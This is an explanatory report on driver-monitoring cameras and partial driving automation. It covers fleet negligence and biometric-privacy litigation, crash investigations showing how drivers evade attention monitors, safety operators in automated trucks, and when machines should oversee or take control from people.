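A company that never bought a camera has no such log, but a court can still find it negligent. No US federal rule requires driver monitoring in trucks. FreightWaves' *NTSB to Feds* reported that the NTSB, the US accident-investigation board, had asked the vehicle-safety regulator to require it after a 2023 crash that killed six people. Truckers News' *NTSB* reported that the board noted the truck had no monitor to alert its inattentive driver. The board's recommendations are not binding, but American courts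 can find a whole industry careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugs carried them. The same argument against companies without cameras will get stronger as more fleets buy them, but a defendant can reply that nobody has shown how many crashes the cameras prevent.

Australia's Heavy Vehicle National Law, which applies in most of the country, requires companies to make their transport work as safe as is reasonably practicable. The national truck-safety regulator reported that a Sydney earthmoving company's fine of A$1.2 million was upheld on appeal after its driver killed a motorist (NHVR, 2026). The company could have seen that something was wrong without a camera, because the driver had serious health problems, needed oxygen around the clock and had a relative along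 on work trips.

### How alerts become proof that the employer knew

Georgia courts ask whether an employer "knew or should have known" that a driver was dangerous, and a few incidents can be enough to send that question to a jury. In *Tuk v. U.S. Xpress* (2021), a case in the US District Court for the Southern District of Georgia, the driver had an old reckless-driving citation, a citation for speeding in a construction zone and a minor collision with a pole. The company argued that these had little in common with the fatal crash, in which he was not speeding. The court let a jury decide whether the company had been negligent in keeping him on.

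A camera can record many incidents in a week. After a crash, the injured person's lawyer tells the company to preserve its data, then uses discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, to obtain the alerts, clips and coaching notes. The lawyer may not need to prove that a manager opened each alert. If the alerts appeared on a dashboard that the company paid for, a jury can conclude that the company should have read them. If the company deletes them once a lawsuit is likely, in order to keep them from the other side, a US federal judge can tell the jury to assume that they were unfavourable to the company.

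A company can have extensive records of a driver's risky behavior before a crash, as Greyhound did in Illinois. In July 2023 one of its buses hit three trucks parked at a rest area, killing three passengers. Lockridge wrote in *Driver Monitoring Tech Won't Prevent Crashes Without Fleet Oversight* (2025) that the camera system had recorded 71 risky events by the driver in the previous year. The NTSB found that two months before the crash he had one of the 20 highest violation scores among the company's 1,054 drivers. Greyhound's manuals and union contract contained no policy for using the cameras in training, coaching or discipline. The company had also lost some disciplinary records, so investigators could not tell whether anyone had spoken to him about his violations.

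The NTSB concluded that Greyhound had missed a driver at high risk of a crash because it did not make full use of the system. The company told Insurance Journal (2025) that it had fully cooperated, and declined further comment because of ongoing litigation. The NTSB does not decide liability, and federal law bars its reports as evidence in damages suits. Lawyers can still seek Greyhound's own records, but they would have to connect those records to fatigue, since a history of speeding does not prove that the company knew the driver drove tired. A police report that described him as fatigued in a 2018 crash might be more useful to them than dozens of speeding alerts.

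Logs can also make a careful company look careless. If a camera gives one false alarm per 100 hours, a driver who works 2,400 hours a year will get about 24 of them. A lawyer could present these as 24 warnings that the company ignored. The log of overridden alerts described earlier would help the company respond, if the company also kept each clip long enough for someone to check the decision to override.

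Even clear proof that an employer knew of a problem may never reach the jury. In many states, courts exclude evidence about hiring, training and supervision if the employer accepts responsibility for its driver's negligence, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Texas has enacted a version of this rule, though victims can still pursue punitive damages in a second phase of the trial. Georgia's Supreme Court abandoned the rule in 2020.

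The employer's failing must also have caused the crash. CCJ's *What does the Werner case mean for the future of nuclear verdicts?* (2025) reported that the Texas Supreme Court had reversed a judgment of nearly $100 million against the trucking company Werner. A pickup driver had lost control, crossed the median and hit Werner's truck. The court held that the pickup's loss of control caused the crash, whatever Werner had done wrong. Even a hundred ignored alerts about phone use would probably not have changed the result unless phone use had contributed to the crash.

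Juries that hear about ignored warnings can award very large sums. In July 2026 a Dallas jury awarded $604 million over a crash that killed three people. The verdict was against the driver, the trucking company and C.H. Robinson, the freight broker that had hired the company. According to Overdrive's *C.H. Robinson hammered in $604M watershed broker liability case*, federal safety alerts had flagged the trucking company for more than a year, and the sick driver had asked to stop. The alerts came from government data, not cameras. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the broker said it would appeal and had argued in its defence that the trucking company had a satisfactory safety rating.

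### Whether it is safer not to look

Because of cases like these, some people argue that a company is legally safer without the records. The best figures on how footage affects cases come from ATRI's 2023 report on driver-facing cameras, as described by Heavy Duty Trucking. These figures are survey respondents' estimates, not counts of actual cases.

| Who estimated, and for which camera | Footage cleared the driver | Footage showed negligence |
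|---|---|---|
| Legal experts, driver-facing, lawsuits | 49% | 39% |
| Insurers, driver-facing, claims | 52% | 38% |
| Legal experts, road-facing, lawsuits | 63% | 36% |

The legal experts were defence lawyers, company lawyers and specialists in litigation or claims. Lawyers for crash victims might have given different figures. The respondents also estimated that 86% of cases with driver-facing footage settle before trial, Transport Topics reported, though most lawsuits settle anyway.

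On these estimates, footage of the driver helps the defence more often than it hurts, but a road-facing camera helps more. Insurers also seem to prefer road-facing cameras. None of those surveyed required driver-facing cameras, while 35% required road-facing ones. Only 21% offered companies with driver-facing cameras a discount on premiums, of between 1% and 10%.

The argument against monitoring drivers rests mainly on the risk from coaching records. The legal experts warned that if a company repeatedly coaches a driver about a habit that later causes a crash, the victim's lawyer can use the notes to show that the company's safety programme failed. Recording trivial mistakes as "incidents" creates similar evidence. Continuous recording increases this risk, and 42% of respondents knew of at least one case in which it had captured something damaging. Most preferred cameras that record only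 around events, yet 77% had seen such a camera miss critical behaviour.

In Texas, not knowing about a risk gives a company some protection from punitive damages, which require it to have known. But ignorance is a weak defence against ordinary negligence, where a court can ask what the company should have known. It also did not end the gross-negligence claim in *Malone*, where the company had no system for noticing that the driver had stopped logging his rest in the sleeper berth. A company can also build up damaging records without a camera. Girards Law Firm's *USDC for ND Texas Denies MSJ Related to Gross Negligence* describes an order that lists examples of sufficient evidence. One example is seven traffic citations, a warning letter and numerous disciplinary actions within three years.

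A lack of footage can also weaken a defendant's case. In a Los Angeles case that ended in a verdict of more than $21 million, the defence said the car in front had braked suddenly without signalling. The victim's lawyer said the truck had no dashcam and the defence had no physical evidence of the sudden braking, according to FreightWaves' *Chalk up another nuclear verdict*.

Vendors, by contrast, overstate what cameras can prove. Transflo's *The $604 Million Question* says a camera in the Dallas case would have replaced speculation with fact, but a camera can break in the crash it is supposed to record. Greyhound's bus had one camera facing the driver and another facing the road, and the manufacturer could not recover video of the crash from either.

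The worst position is to collect alerts and ignore them, as Centurion and Greyhound did. A company that cannot review every minor event should store fewer kinds of event and follow up on all those it keeps. The experts also advised periodically deleting routine coaching clips and keeping crash footage until the deadline for filing a lawsuit has passed, usually two years. Not monitoring at all might help a company in a few lawsuits, but the company would also lose the chance to prevent the crashes that led to them.

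### What a vendor owes when the system fails

If the camera missed the driver's closed eyes, the Texas family could sue the vendor. They would have to show that a safer design was feasible and that the defect was a cause of their injuries. The vendor would reply that drivers often keep driving after a correct alert, and the trials described earlier support that.

A recent verdict in Washington State suggests that juries may be reluctant to hold manufacturers liable for leaving out safety technology. In *Burgess v. Daimler Truck North America*, the plaintiffs argued that a truck should have had automatic braking for pedestrians. Daimler won at trial in May 2026, according to Shook (2026), the law firm that defended it. Shook calls the verdict an important precedent, but it does not bind other courts. The case also differs from one in which an installed system failed.

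The employer's claim against the vendor depends mostly on their contract. Software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees and exclude claims for lost business. If a fleet pays $30 a month for each of 500 cameras, the cap is $180,000, which would cover little of a serious injury claim. The family never signed the contract, so the cap does not limit what they can claim from the vendor.

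Vendors often promise more in their marketing than in their contracts. Seeing Machines' *World-Leading Driver Fatigue and Distraction Technology* tells Australian fleets that its system can help them comply with transport safety law. Zonar's *Inside the $604 Million Nuclear Verdict Rewriting Fleet Liability* says the argument that a fleet endangers the public "falls apart" if the fleet has logged a coaching response to every unsafe event. That log would be less convincing if it showed that the driver had received the same coaching six times. False claims cost Motive $30.3 million in arbitration, but the money went to Samsara, a competitor. A buyer who relies on a promise about detection rates, false alarms or notice of updates should have it written into the contract, because many contracts exclude promises made outside them.

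Injured people will soon have a stronger claim in the European Union. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and it makes manufacturers liable for defects that arise from updates they control. Several provisions could matter to someone injured after a monitor failed:

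- When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider any failure to prevent damage if that was the product's whole purpose. This description fits a drowsiness alarm well.
- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses.
- If the product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
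- The driver's negligence does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, though the manufacturer may seek a contribution from others.

The manufacturer also cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the victim. The directive helps a trucking company much less, because only individuals can claim and it does not cover property used solely for business. A missed event will not automatically prove a defect, since nobody can reasonably expect a detector to catch everything. Courts will have to decide how many misses make a detector defective, and they have no standard test for aftermarket cameras to guide them. Once the AI Act's postponed duties apply, a breach of its safety requirements could help a victim prove a defect.

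### Lawsuits over face scans and recordings

A monitoring system can lead to lawsuits even without a crash. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints and scans of face geometry. Before collecting them, a company must explain in writing why it wants them and how long it will keep them, and get written consent. It must also publish a schedule for deleting them. People can sue over a violation even if it did them no further harm.

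Several defendants have settled with drivers:

| Defendant | Settlement | Amount per driver |
|---|---|---|
| Lytx, camera vendor | $4.25 million | About $631 for Illinois residents, $845 for others |
| Maverick Transportation, a fleet using Lytx | $56,800 | $800 on average, before any fees |
| Samsara, camera vendor | $3.95 million | – |
| Lily Transportation, a fleet using Samsara | $132,300 | About $463 |
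| BNSF, a railway | $75 million | About $1,000 |

*Each driver’s payout in Lytx Illinois biometrics case* (FreightWaves) gives the payments in the Lytx settlement. *Driver AI Surveillance Data Collection Class Suit Settled With Lytx For $4.25M* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the fleet in that case had paid separately for 71 drivers. *Lily Transportation Driver-Facing Camera Settlement* (Claim Depot) describes a class of drivers who had not given written consent. The BNSF case concerned how the railway checked truck drivers at its gates, not cameras in cabs (Wood, 2024, *BNSF's $75M BIPA Deal With Truckers Nears Final OK*).

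Lytx denies breaking the law. It says its software detects what drivers do, not who they are, and does not collect face geometry. The court refused to dismiss the case, and one of the drivers' law firms says the court reasoned that the Act applies even if nobody uses the data to identify people. Because the case settled, no court decided whether Lytx's system broke the law. The claim against Samsara was more specific and concerned Camera ID, a feature customers could enable, according to the *Karling v. Samsara Inc. Settlement Agreement*. *$3.95M Samsara Dash Cam Settlement Ends Class Action Lawsuit* (2025) gave 16 October 2025 as the date of the final approval hearing.

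The Lytx settlement also matters to fleets based outside Illinois. Willkie's *Illinois judge approves $4.25 million class action settlement* (2025) reported that it covered anyone who had driven with the system in Illinois, so a driver from another state who was only passing through could qualify.

Potential damages have fallen sharply. A 2024 amendment limited people to one recovery each, instead of one per scan. In April 2026 a federal appeals court ruled in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that the amendment also applied to pending cases, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026). Reed Smith's *The Clay Decision* puts the limit at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional one. A driver scanned once on each of 200 shifts could previously have sought $200,000 for negligence, but can now seek only $1,000. The total is still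 a large risk for a vendor. Lytx and Maverick put the pool of potential class members at about 85,000, which would mean $85 million at $1,000 each, 20 times what Lytx paid.

Scirica (2026), in *Fleets, cameras, and AI*, warns that US state laws on wiretapping, biometrics and notice differ, so fleets have to adapt their policies to each state. Recording sound is the easiest way to break these laws. Most states allow a recording if one person in the conversation consents, but California and several others generally require everyone's consent to record a private conversation. Recording a driver's phone call home could therefore be illegal, and ATRI's legal experts recommended removing audio recording altogether. In Australia, New South Wales generally requires employers to give workers 14 days' written notice before starting camera surveillance.

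### Dismissal after a false alarm

A driver fired over a false alarm has few remedies in most of the United States, because employers can usually dismiss people for any reason the law does not specifically forbid. A union contract may require a good reason. Federal law also protects truck drivers who report safety violations or refuse to drive when they are too tired to drive safely. Rodrigo Garcia, the fuel-truck driver described earlier, alleges this kind of retaliation in his lawsuit. Drivers might also have a discrimination claim if the camera misreads them because of their race or a disability, but they would need data on the camera's errors, which few vendors publish.

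Drivers in some other countries have better protection. In Great Britain, an employment tribunal hearing an unfair dismissal claim asks whether the employer had reasonable grounds to believe in the misconduct and investigated it reasonably. A manager who never watched the clip would probably fail that test. Australia's Fair Work Commission can order an employer to take back an unfairly dismissed driver or pay up to 26 weeks' wages. These protections give employers a financial reason to check an alert before dismissing a driver, which American law often does not.

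### Whether the blame falls on the operator

In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people working with automated systems can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for failures they had little control over, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Driver monitoring could make this worse, because it produces detailed evidence about the driver and much less about whoever set the driver's work schedule.

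In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself, and video from inside the car showed that the safety driver had been looking down. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB found that she had been distracted by her phone, but it also criticised Uber, which rarely reviewed the footage of its operators that could have revealed such behaviour before the crash.

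Operators do not always take all the blame. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds responsible for a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages (Hanson Bridgett, 2025). After truck crashes, employers and their insurers usually pay most of the compensation, since few drivers could afford it. The worry that operators will take the blame is more justified for prison sentences and lost jobs, which an employer cannot take on for the driver. In the Centurion case, the driver went to prison and the company paid a fine smaller than the price of a new truck.

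People usually reply that clear duties on employers can prevent this, and Australia has gone further than most countries. Hamilton Locke describes the aftermath of a 2020 crash in which a drugged and fatigued truck driver killed four police officers in Melbourne. In January 2024 a court sentenced the trucking company's national operations manager to three years in prison for recklessly exposing people to the risk of death or serious injury. The risk of prison gives managers a personal reason to act on an alert.

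Duties have less effect if the penalties are small. NHVR's *Transport company prosecuted following a fatal collision* (2024) describes a Victorian company whose drivers committed 202 fatigue-related breaches in two months. One of its drivers killed a two-year-old child in a crash. The company and its director pleaded guilty, but the company was fined A$45,000, less than 3% of the maximum.

Drivers also need enough control to justify the blame they receive. Participants in a 2020 NHVR project on detection technology asked for a legal right for drivers to stop when too tired, which no employer could challenge, and a matching power for companies to order a driver to stop. If both existed, it would be fairer to blame a driver who carried on after an alarm, or a dispatcher who saw the alert and let the truck continue. Without them, a driver may have to choose between stopping and keeping the job,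 but the log will record only that the alarm sounded and the truck kept moving.

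## When people and AI oversee each other

In an ordinary truck, a driver who ignores an alarm is still steering. In a partly automated car, software steers and controls the speed while the driver oversees it, watching the road and staying ready to take over. A separate driver monitoring system oversees the driver by checking that they are watching the road.

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites decades of research showing that humans struggle to stay attentive when all they have to do is watch automation. The two main tools carmakers use to check attention are a steering wheel sensor that detects the small turning force of a driver's hands and a camera that tracks the driver's eyes and head.

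### How drivers adapt to attention reminders

*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes two studies that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one, reported in *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), the researchers lent 29 people near Boston a Volvo S90 for four weeks each. Volvo's dealers updated the car's software twice during the project, so the researchers analysed three groups separately, with ten, ten and nine drivers.

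All three groups ate, groomed themselves or handled devices more often with the automation on than when driving unaided. The first two groups became more distracted in their second fortnight. The third group was distracted from the start, for more than 30% of the time it used the automation.

The third group also had the improved attention reminders, with a red icon and pulsing tones. But the researchers had recruited these nine people because they drove a lot on motorways, and their training emphasised the benefits of the automation, while the earlier groups heard more about its limits. The group's results therefore do not show that better reminders backfire.

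Watching the drivers' hands would have revealed little of the problem. The third group spent 22.6% of its total motorway driving time, with and without automation, on tasks that occupied the eyes and hands, but had both hands off the wheel for only 0.7% of that total. A driver can hold the wheel with one hand and a phone with the other. One driver steered with a leg, which the researchers also counted as steering.

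In the other study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot measured attention only by the force on the steering wheel. If it detected no force, it showed a reminder, then gave louder and more urgent warnings, and finally slowed the car to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. They had at least one hand on the wheel during about half of the warnings, so many were arguably false alarms. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. The same driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts.

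Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% while escalations fell by 64%. Around the time of each reminder, drivers looked away more, did more unrelated things and more often took both hands off the wheel. They also let go again sooner once the reminder stopped. A carmaker that counted only escalations would miss this and think its drivers had become much more attentive. *Finding windows of opportunity* (2025), the full paper on this study, concludes that drivers learned the sequence of warnings and found gaps in it for other activities.

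The Tesla drivers clearly learned to meet the sensor's requirements faster than they learned to watch the road. But fourteen drivers are too few to show how common this is, and neither study measured crashes. Several short lapses may also be less dangerous than one long one.

### What cameras missed in two fatal crashes

A camera can track where a driver is looking, so it should be harder to fool with a nudge of the wheel, but it can still be fooled. IIHS rated 14 partial automation systems in 2024, and none met all its requirements for monitoring drivers, according to its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. BMW's system did not react when testers covered the driver's face or the camera. Ford's systems came closest to meeting the requirements, but they did not detect when the driver's hands were busy with something else.

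Ford's camera system was on in both crashes the NTSB investigated. In each, a Mustang Mach-E was driving itself hands-free at over 70 mph at night when it hit a stationary car, and neither the driver nor the Mach-E braked.

In San Antonio in February 2024, the driver kept looking at the central screen. The camera recorded where he looked in the last five seconds:

| Where he looked | For how long |
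|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

The car covered about 165 metres in that time, and he watched the road for one second. Ford's system gave a warning only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and each brief glance at the road restarted the timer. The system had warned him twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. He presumably looked up each time and then went back to the screen.

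Euro NCAP's test for its top safety ratings would probably have caught this. It requires a warning once a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds within 30, and the count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Unless he looked at the road for two full seconds in that time, a warning would have been due at least five seconds before impact, though he might have ignored that one too.

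In Philadelphia a week later, the camera recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen for all of the five seconds before the crash. An image from two seconds before impact shows her upright, eyes open, holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone held there. The system consistently classified his gaze as "Front Windshield".

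The NTSB attributed that driver's failure to react to alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by her phone. She was also driving about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. Even if a better camera had spotted the phone, an impaired driver might still have been in charge of the car.

Ford told CarPro that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures (*NTSB cites driver inattention in BlueCruise fatal crashes*). This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because a monitor can work as designed and still count a 0.4-second glance as attention. The NTSB wants American regulators to require monitors that add up short glances and can distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road.

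Two crashes can't show how often such monitors fail, and crash investigations don't capture the crashes that monitors prevent. Better statistics are hard to get. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later from the investigators. Tesla, whose cars transmit much more crash data, accounts for about 85% of the partial-automation incidents that carmakers have reported to the US government since 2021. That figure probably reflects Tesla's reporting and the number of its cars on the road, so it can't be used to rank the systems.

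The combination is even harder to check when one company makes the car and another makes the automation. TechRadar's *The NHTSA investigates Comma’s self-driving kit after a string of crashes* reported that the US vehicle-safety regulator was investigating an aftermarket hands-free kit, fitted in more than 30,000 vehicles, after five crashes that killed three people. The investigation has not yet established whether the kit was at fault.

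### Safety operators in automated trucks

Companies that test automated trucks often put a safety operator behind the wheel. An ordinary driver watches automation for part of a trip, but a safety operator may do almost nothing else for a whole shift. If the truck drives well, the operator could go days without having to step in, and attention tends to drift during such stretches.

The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, which ran the camera tests described earlier, has also worked on how fleets could monitor these operators for fatigue and inattention. It warns fleets about false alarms, which are a bigger problem here than in an ordinary truck.

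A monitor designed for ordinary driving may flag the operator's normal behaviour, such as resting both hands near the wheel without turning it, or glancing at a display that shows what the truck's sensors have detected. False alarms can do harm by drawing the operator's attention to the monitor when the truck may need help. If operators are well chosen and well rested, real lapses will be rare, so most alerts will be false even with a good detector.

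Current products still have this problem. TRL's *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation*, a summary of the British review by Deans and colleagues, describes some camera systems as highly developed but reports continuing concern about high rates of false alerts. A company should therefore test a monitor on its own safety operators, in its own trucks, before relying on results from people who were driving.

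It also should not use the monitor as a reason to remove other protections. Before the fatal Uber crash described earlier, the company had cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one, even though it rarely reviewed the footage from inside the cars. A second operator would have been expensive but might have noticed immediately that the first was looking at a phone.

### How the loop fails

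Failures of the automation, the driver and the monitor can be related, so the three should not be treated as independent safeguards. Suppose the automation misses one hazard in 1,000, the driver is inattentive 10% of the time, and the monitor fails to rouse an inattentive driver one time in five. If these failures were unrelated, all three would coincide for one hazard in 50,000. The invented figures below show what happens when they are related.

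| | Driver inattentive | Monitor fails to rouse driver | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated failures | 10% | 20% | 1 in 50,000 hazards |
| Automation makes the driver less attentive | 30% | 20% | 1 in 16,700 |
| Driver also learns what the monitor misses | 30% | 80% | 1 in 4,200 |

The risk in the last row is 12 times as high as in the first, although the automation is no worse. The studies above give reasons to expect both changes, since drivers did more unrelated things with automation on and learned which kinds of inattention would not set off the monitor. A monitor that catches 80% of lapses among new drivers may catch far fewer after a month, because the drivers have given up only the lapses it can detect.

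Driver monitors can miss inattention because they measure proxies for it, such as force on the wheel or the direction of the eyes, which are easier to measure than attention itself. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, Autopilot detected the driver's hands for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was on, which was a clear warning sign. In the Philadelphia crash, however, the monitor's readings indicated an attentive driver until the moment of impact.

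A single cause can also defeat several safeguards at once. Both Ford crashes happened in the dark, and in both the car in front swerved out of the way moments before the impact, which gave the driver and the car's sensors very little time to see the stationary vehicle. According to the NTSB, these conditions were probably beyond what the car's automatic braking could handle. Sometimes the design removes a safeguard. Uber's test car switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, so only the operator was left to catch that software's mistakes.

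Carmakers and drivers may also each do less for safety because they expect the other to do more. Ford let drivers set a cruising speed up to 20 mph above the limit and left them to judge whether the car could still stop in time. But in an IIHS survey cited by the NTSB, 12% to 52% of owners, depending on the make, were comfortable treating their partly automated car as fully self-driving.

One way to keep drivers engaged is to give them more to do. Some systems stay on when the driver makes small steering corrections, and others switch off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners, and suggests that drivers may be less willing to step in if they have to reactivate the system every time. The survey relied on owners' accounts of their own behavior, and their cars differed in other ways. Allowing manual steering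 is still a sensible approach, because steering shows that the driver is involved without the need for a camera.

The simplest remedy is to use less automation. In an IIHS comparison of cars from two manufacturers, partial automation did not lower crash rates beyond what collision warnings and emergency braking had already achieved. If that holds for newer systems, drivers are accepting the risks of this mutual oversight for convenience.

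### Whether AI should oversee people in other work

Some people may see driver monitoring as a reason for employers to use AI much more widely to oversee people in other kinds of work. They may argue that machines notice some human lapses better than people do, and that warnings reduce those lapses.

**Machines notice some lapses when no person is there to see them.** The Australian freight company's cameras caught eye closures that its dispatchers could not have seen. The advantage is less clear when a competent colleague is present. In the European study of airline crews, existing sensors were judged slower and less accurate than a co-pilot at noticing incapacitation.

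The claim also depends on how narrow the task is. A reviewer can look at a three-second clip and agree that a driver's eyes were closed. Most mistakes in other jobs are errors of judgement, which have no such outward sign. A camera could show that a radiologist had dozed off, but not that she had misread a scan. To detect that, the software would have to read the scan itself. It might do so very well, but the hospital would need evidence about its diagnoses, because a good record of detecting drowsiness in truck drivers wouldn't show that it could read scans.

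**Warnings can reduce some lapses.** The transport evidence is mixed. Alarms greatly reduced eye closures in the Australian fleet, especially once the company also responded, but the unreliable alarm in the American randomised trial did little. The Tesla drivers responded to warnings faster but paid less attention. Warnings can reduce the lapse that the system measures, particularly if somebody acts on them, but people may lapse in other ways.

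Many hospitals already use similar software, which warns doctors about dangerous doses and combinations of drugs. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these safety alerts. Some of those overrides were no doubt correct, since many of the alerts were of little use. But if doctors routinely dismiss a warning, it is unlikely to prevent a serious mistake.

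Warnings also work better on the road because they take little time. Suppose 100 people each work 40 hours a week and a monitor gives one false alarm per 100 hours, or 40 a week in total. If the people are drivers who spend three seconds on each alarm, the group loses two minutes a week, but if they are doctors who spend ten minutes rechecking a decision each time, it loses almost seven hours and patients wait longer.

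Even if both claims are true, they don't show that AI should oversee people in other work. Fewer lapses would also have to mean less harm. No link has been established between eye closures and crashes, which shows how hard this is to prove even when the harm is as visible as a wrecked truck. In other jobs, the harm may be invisible. If software persuades a manager to reject a job applicant, nobody finds out how well that person would have done, so nobody can tell whether the software was right.

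The conclusion also assumes that the human can overrule the machine. A driver can dismiss a mistaken drowsiness warning and keep driving. An office worker may formally have the same right but, if the employer counts how often each person disagrees with the software, be afraid to use it and treat the software's advice as an order.

A narrower and much stronger version of the argument is that AI can reasonably check people in other work when the lapse is easy to define, someone can quickly verify the alert, the response is brief, and the person is free to reject it. A device that warns a crane operator about a worker under the load could meet all of these conditions, while software that scores a teacher's dedication from video would meet almost none. The employer should test any such system in the job where it will be used, because results from trucking may not apply to other jobs.

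### When the machine should take control

The right to overrule a machine does not help someone who is unconscious. If a driver passes out from a heart attack at 70 mph, the car will crash unless it takes over. This is the strongest argument for letting a machine take control, and the fighter-jet system described earlier has already saved pilots this way.

The same reasoning applies to a driver who is awake but has too little time to react. From September 2029, most new light vehicles in the United States must be able to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, and must at least apply the brakes at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph, as in San Antonio, would hit a stationary car at about 39 mph if it began to brake hard 146 feet away. According to a study of rear-end collisions that the board cites, the lower impact speed would cut the probability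 of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%. The rule does not require a car at 74 mph to brake that early, so the real benefit may be smaller.

Emergency braking measures the distance to an obstacle, acts for a second or two and gives control back, without having to judge the driver's state of mind. Stopping the car because the driver seems unresponsive is riskier, because the detector may be wrong and a stopped car is itself a hazard. The Honda in San Antonio was stationary in the middle lane of a motorway, probably with its hazard lights flashing, and its driver died when the Ford hit it. A car that takes over from an unconscious driver should therefore try to reach the hard shoulder before it stops, and call for help.

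Letting the human overrule the machine can also be dangerous. In July 2026, the NTSB found that a Tesla driver in Texas had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the car's automation before the car hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman, as Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reported. A car that refused to accelerate might have saved her, but it might also trap a driver who needs to get off a railway crossing. Some cars already limit acceleration only at low speed, when they detect an obstacle close ahead. This is better than abolishing the override, because people may need to overrule software that acts on a false reading, as pilots did in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

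In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about a far larger transfer of authority: whether people should willingly hand control to superintelligent AI. Axios attributed support for doing so to some employees of the AI company Anthropic, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against handing over society or losing human control, according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He opposes letting AI govern people, but thinks that giving it more independence in specific tasks, such as driving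 a car, is clearly desirable in many cases.
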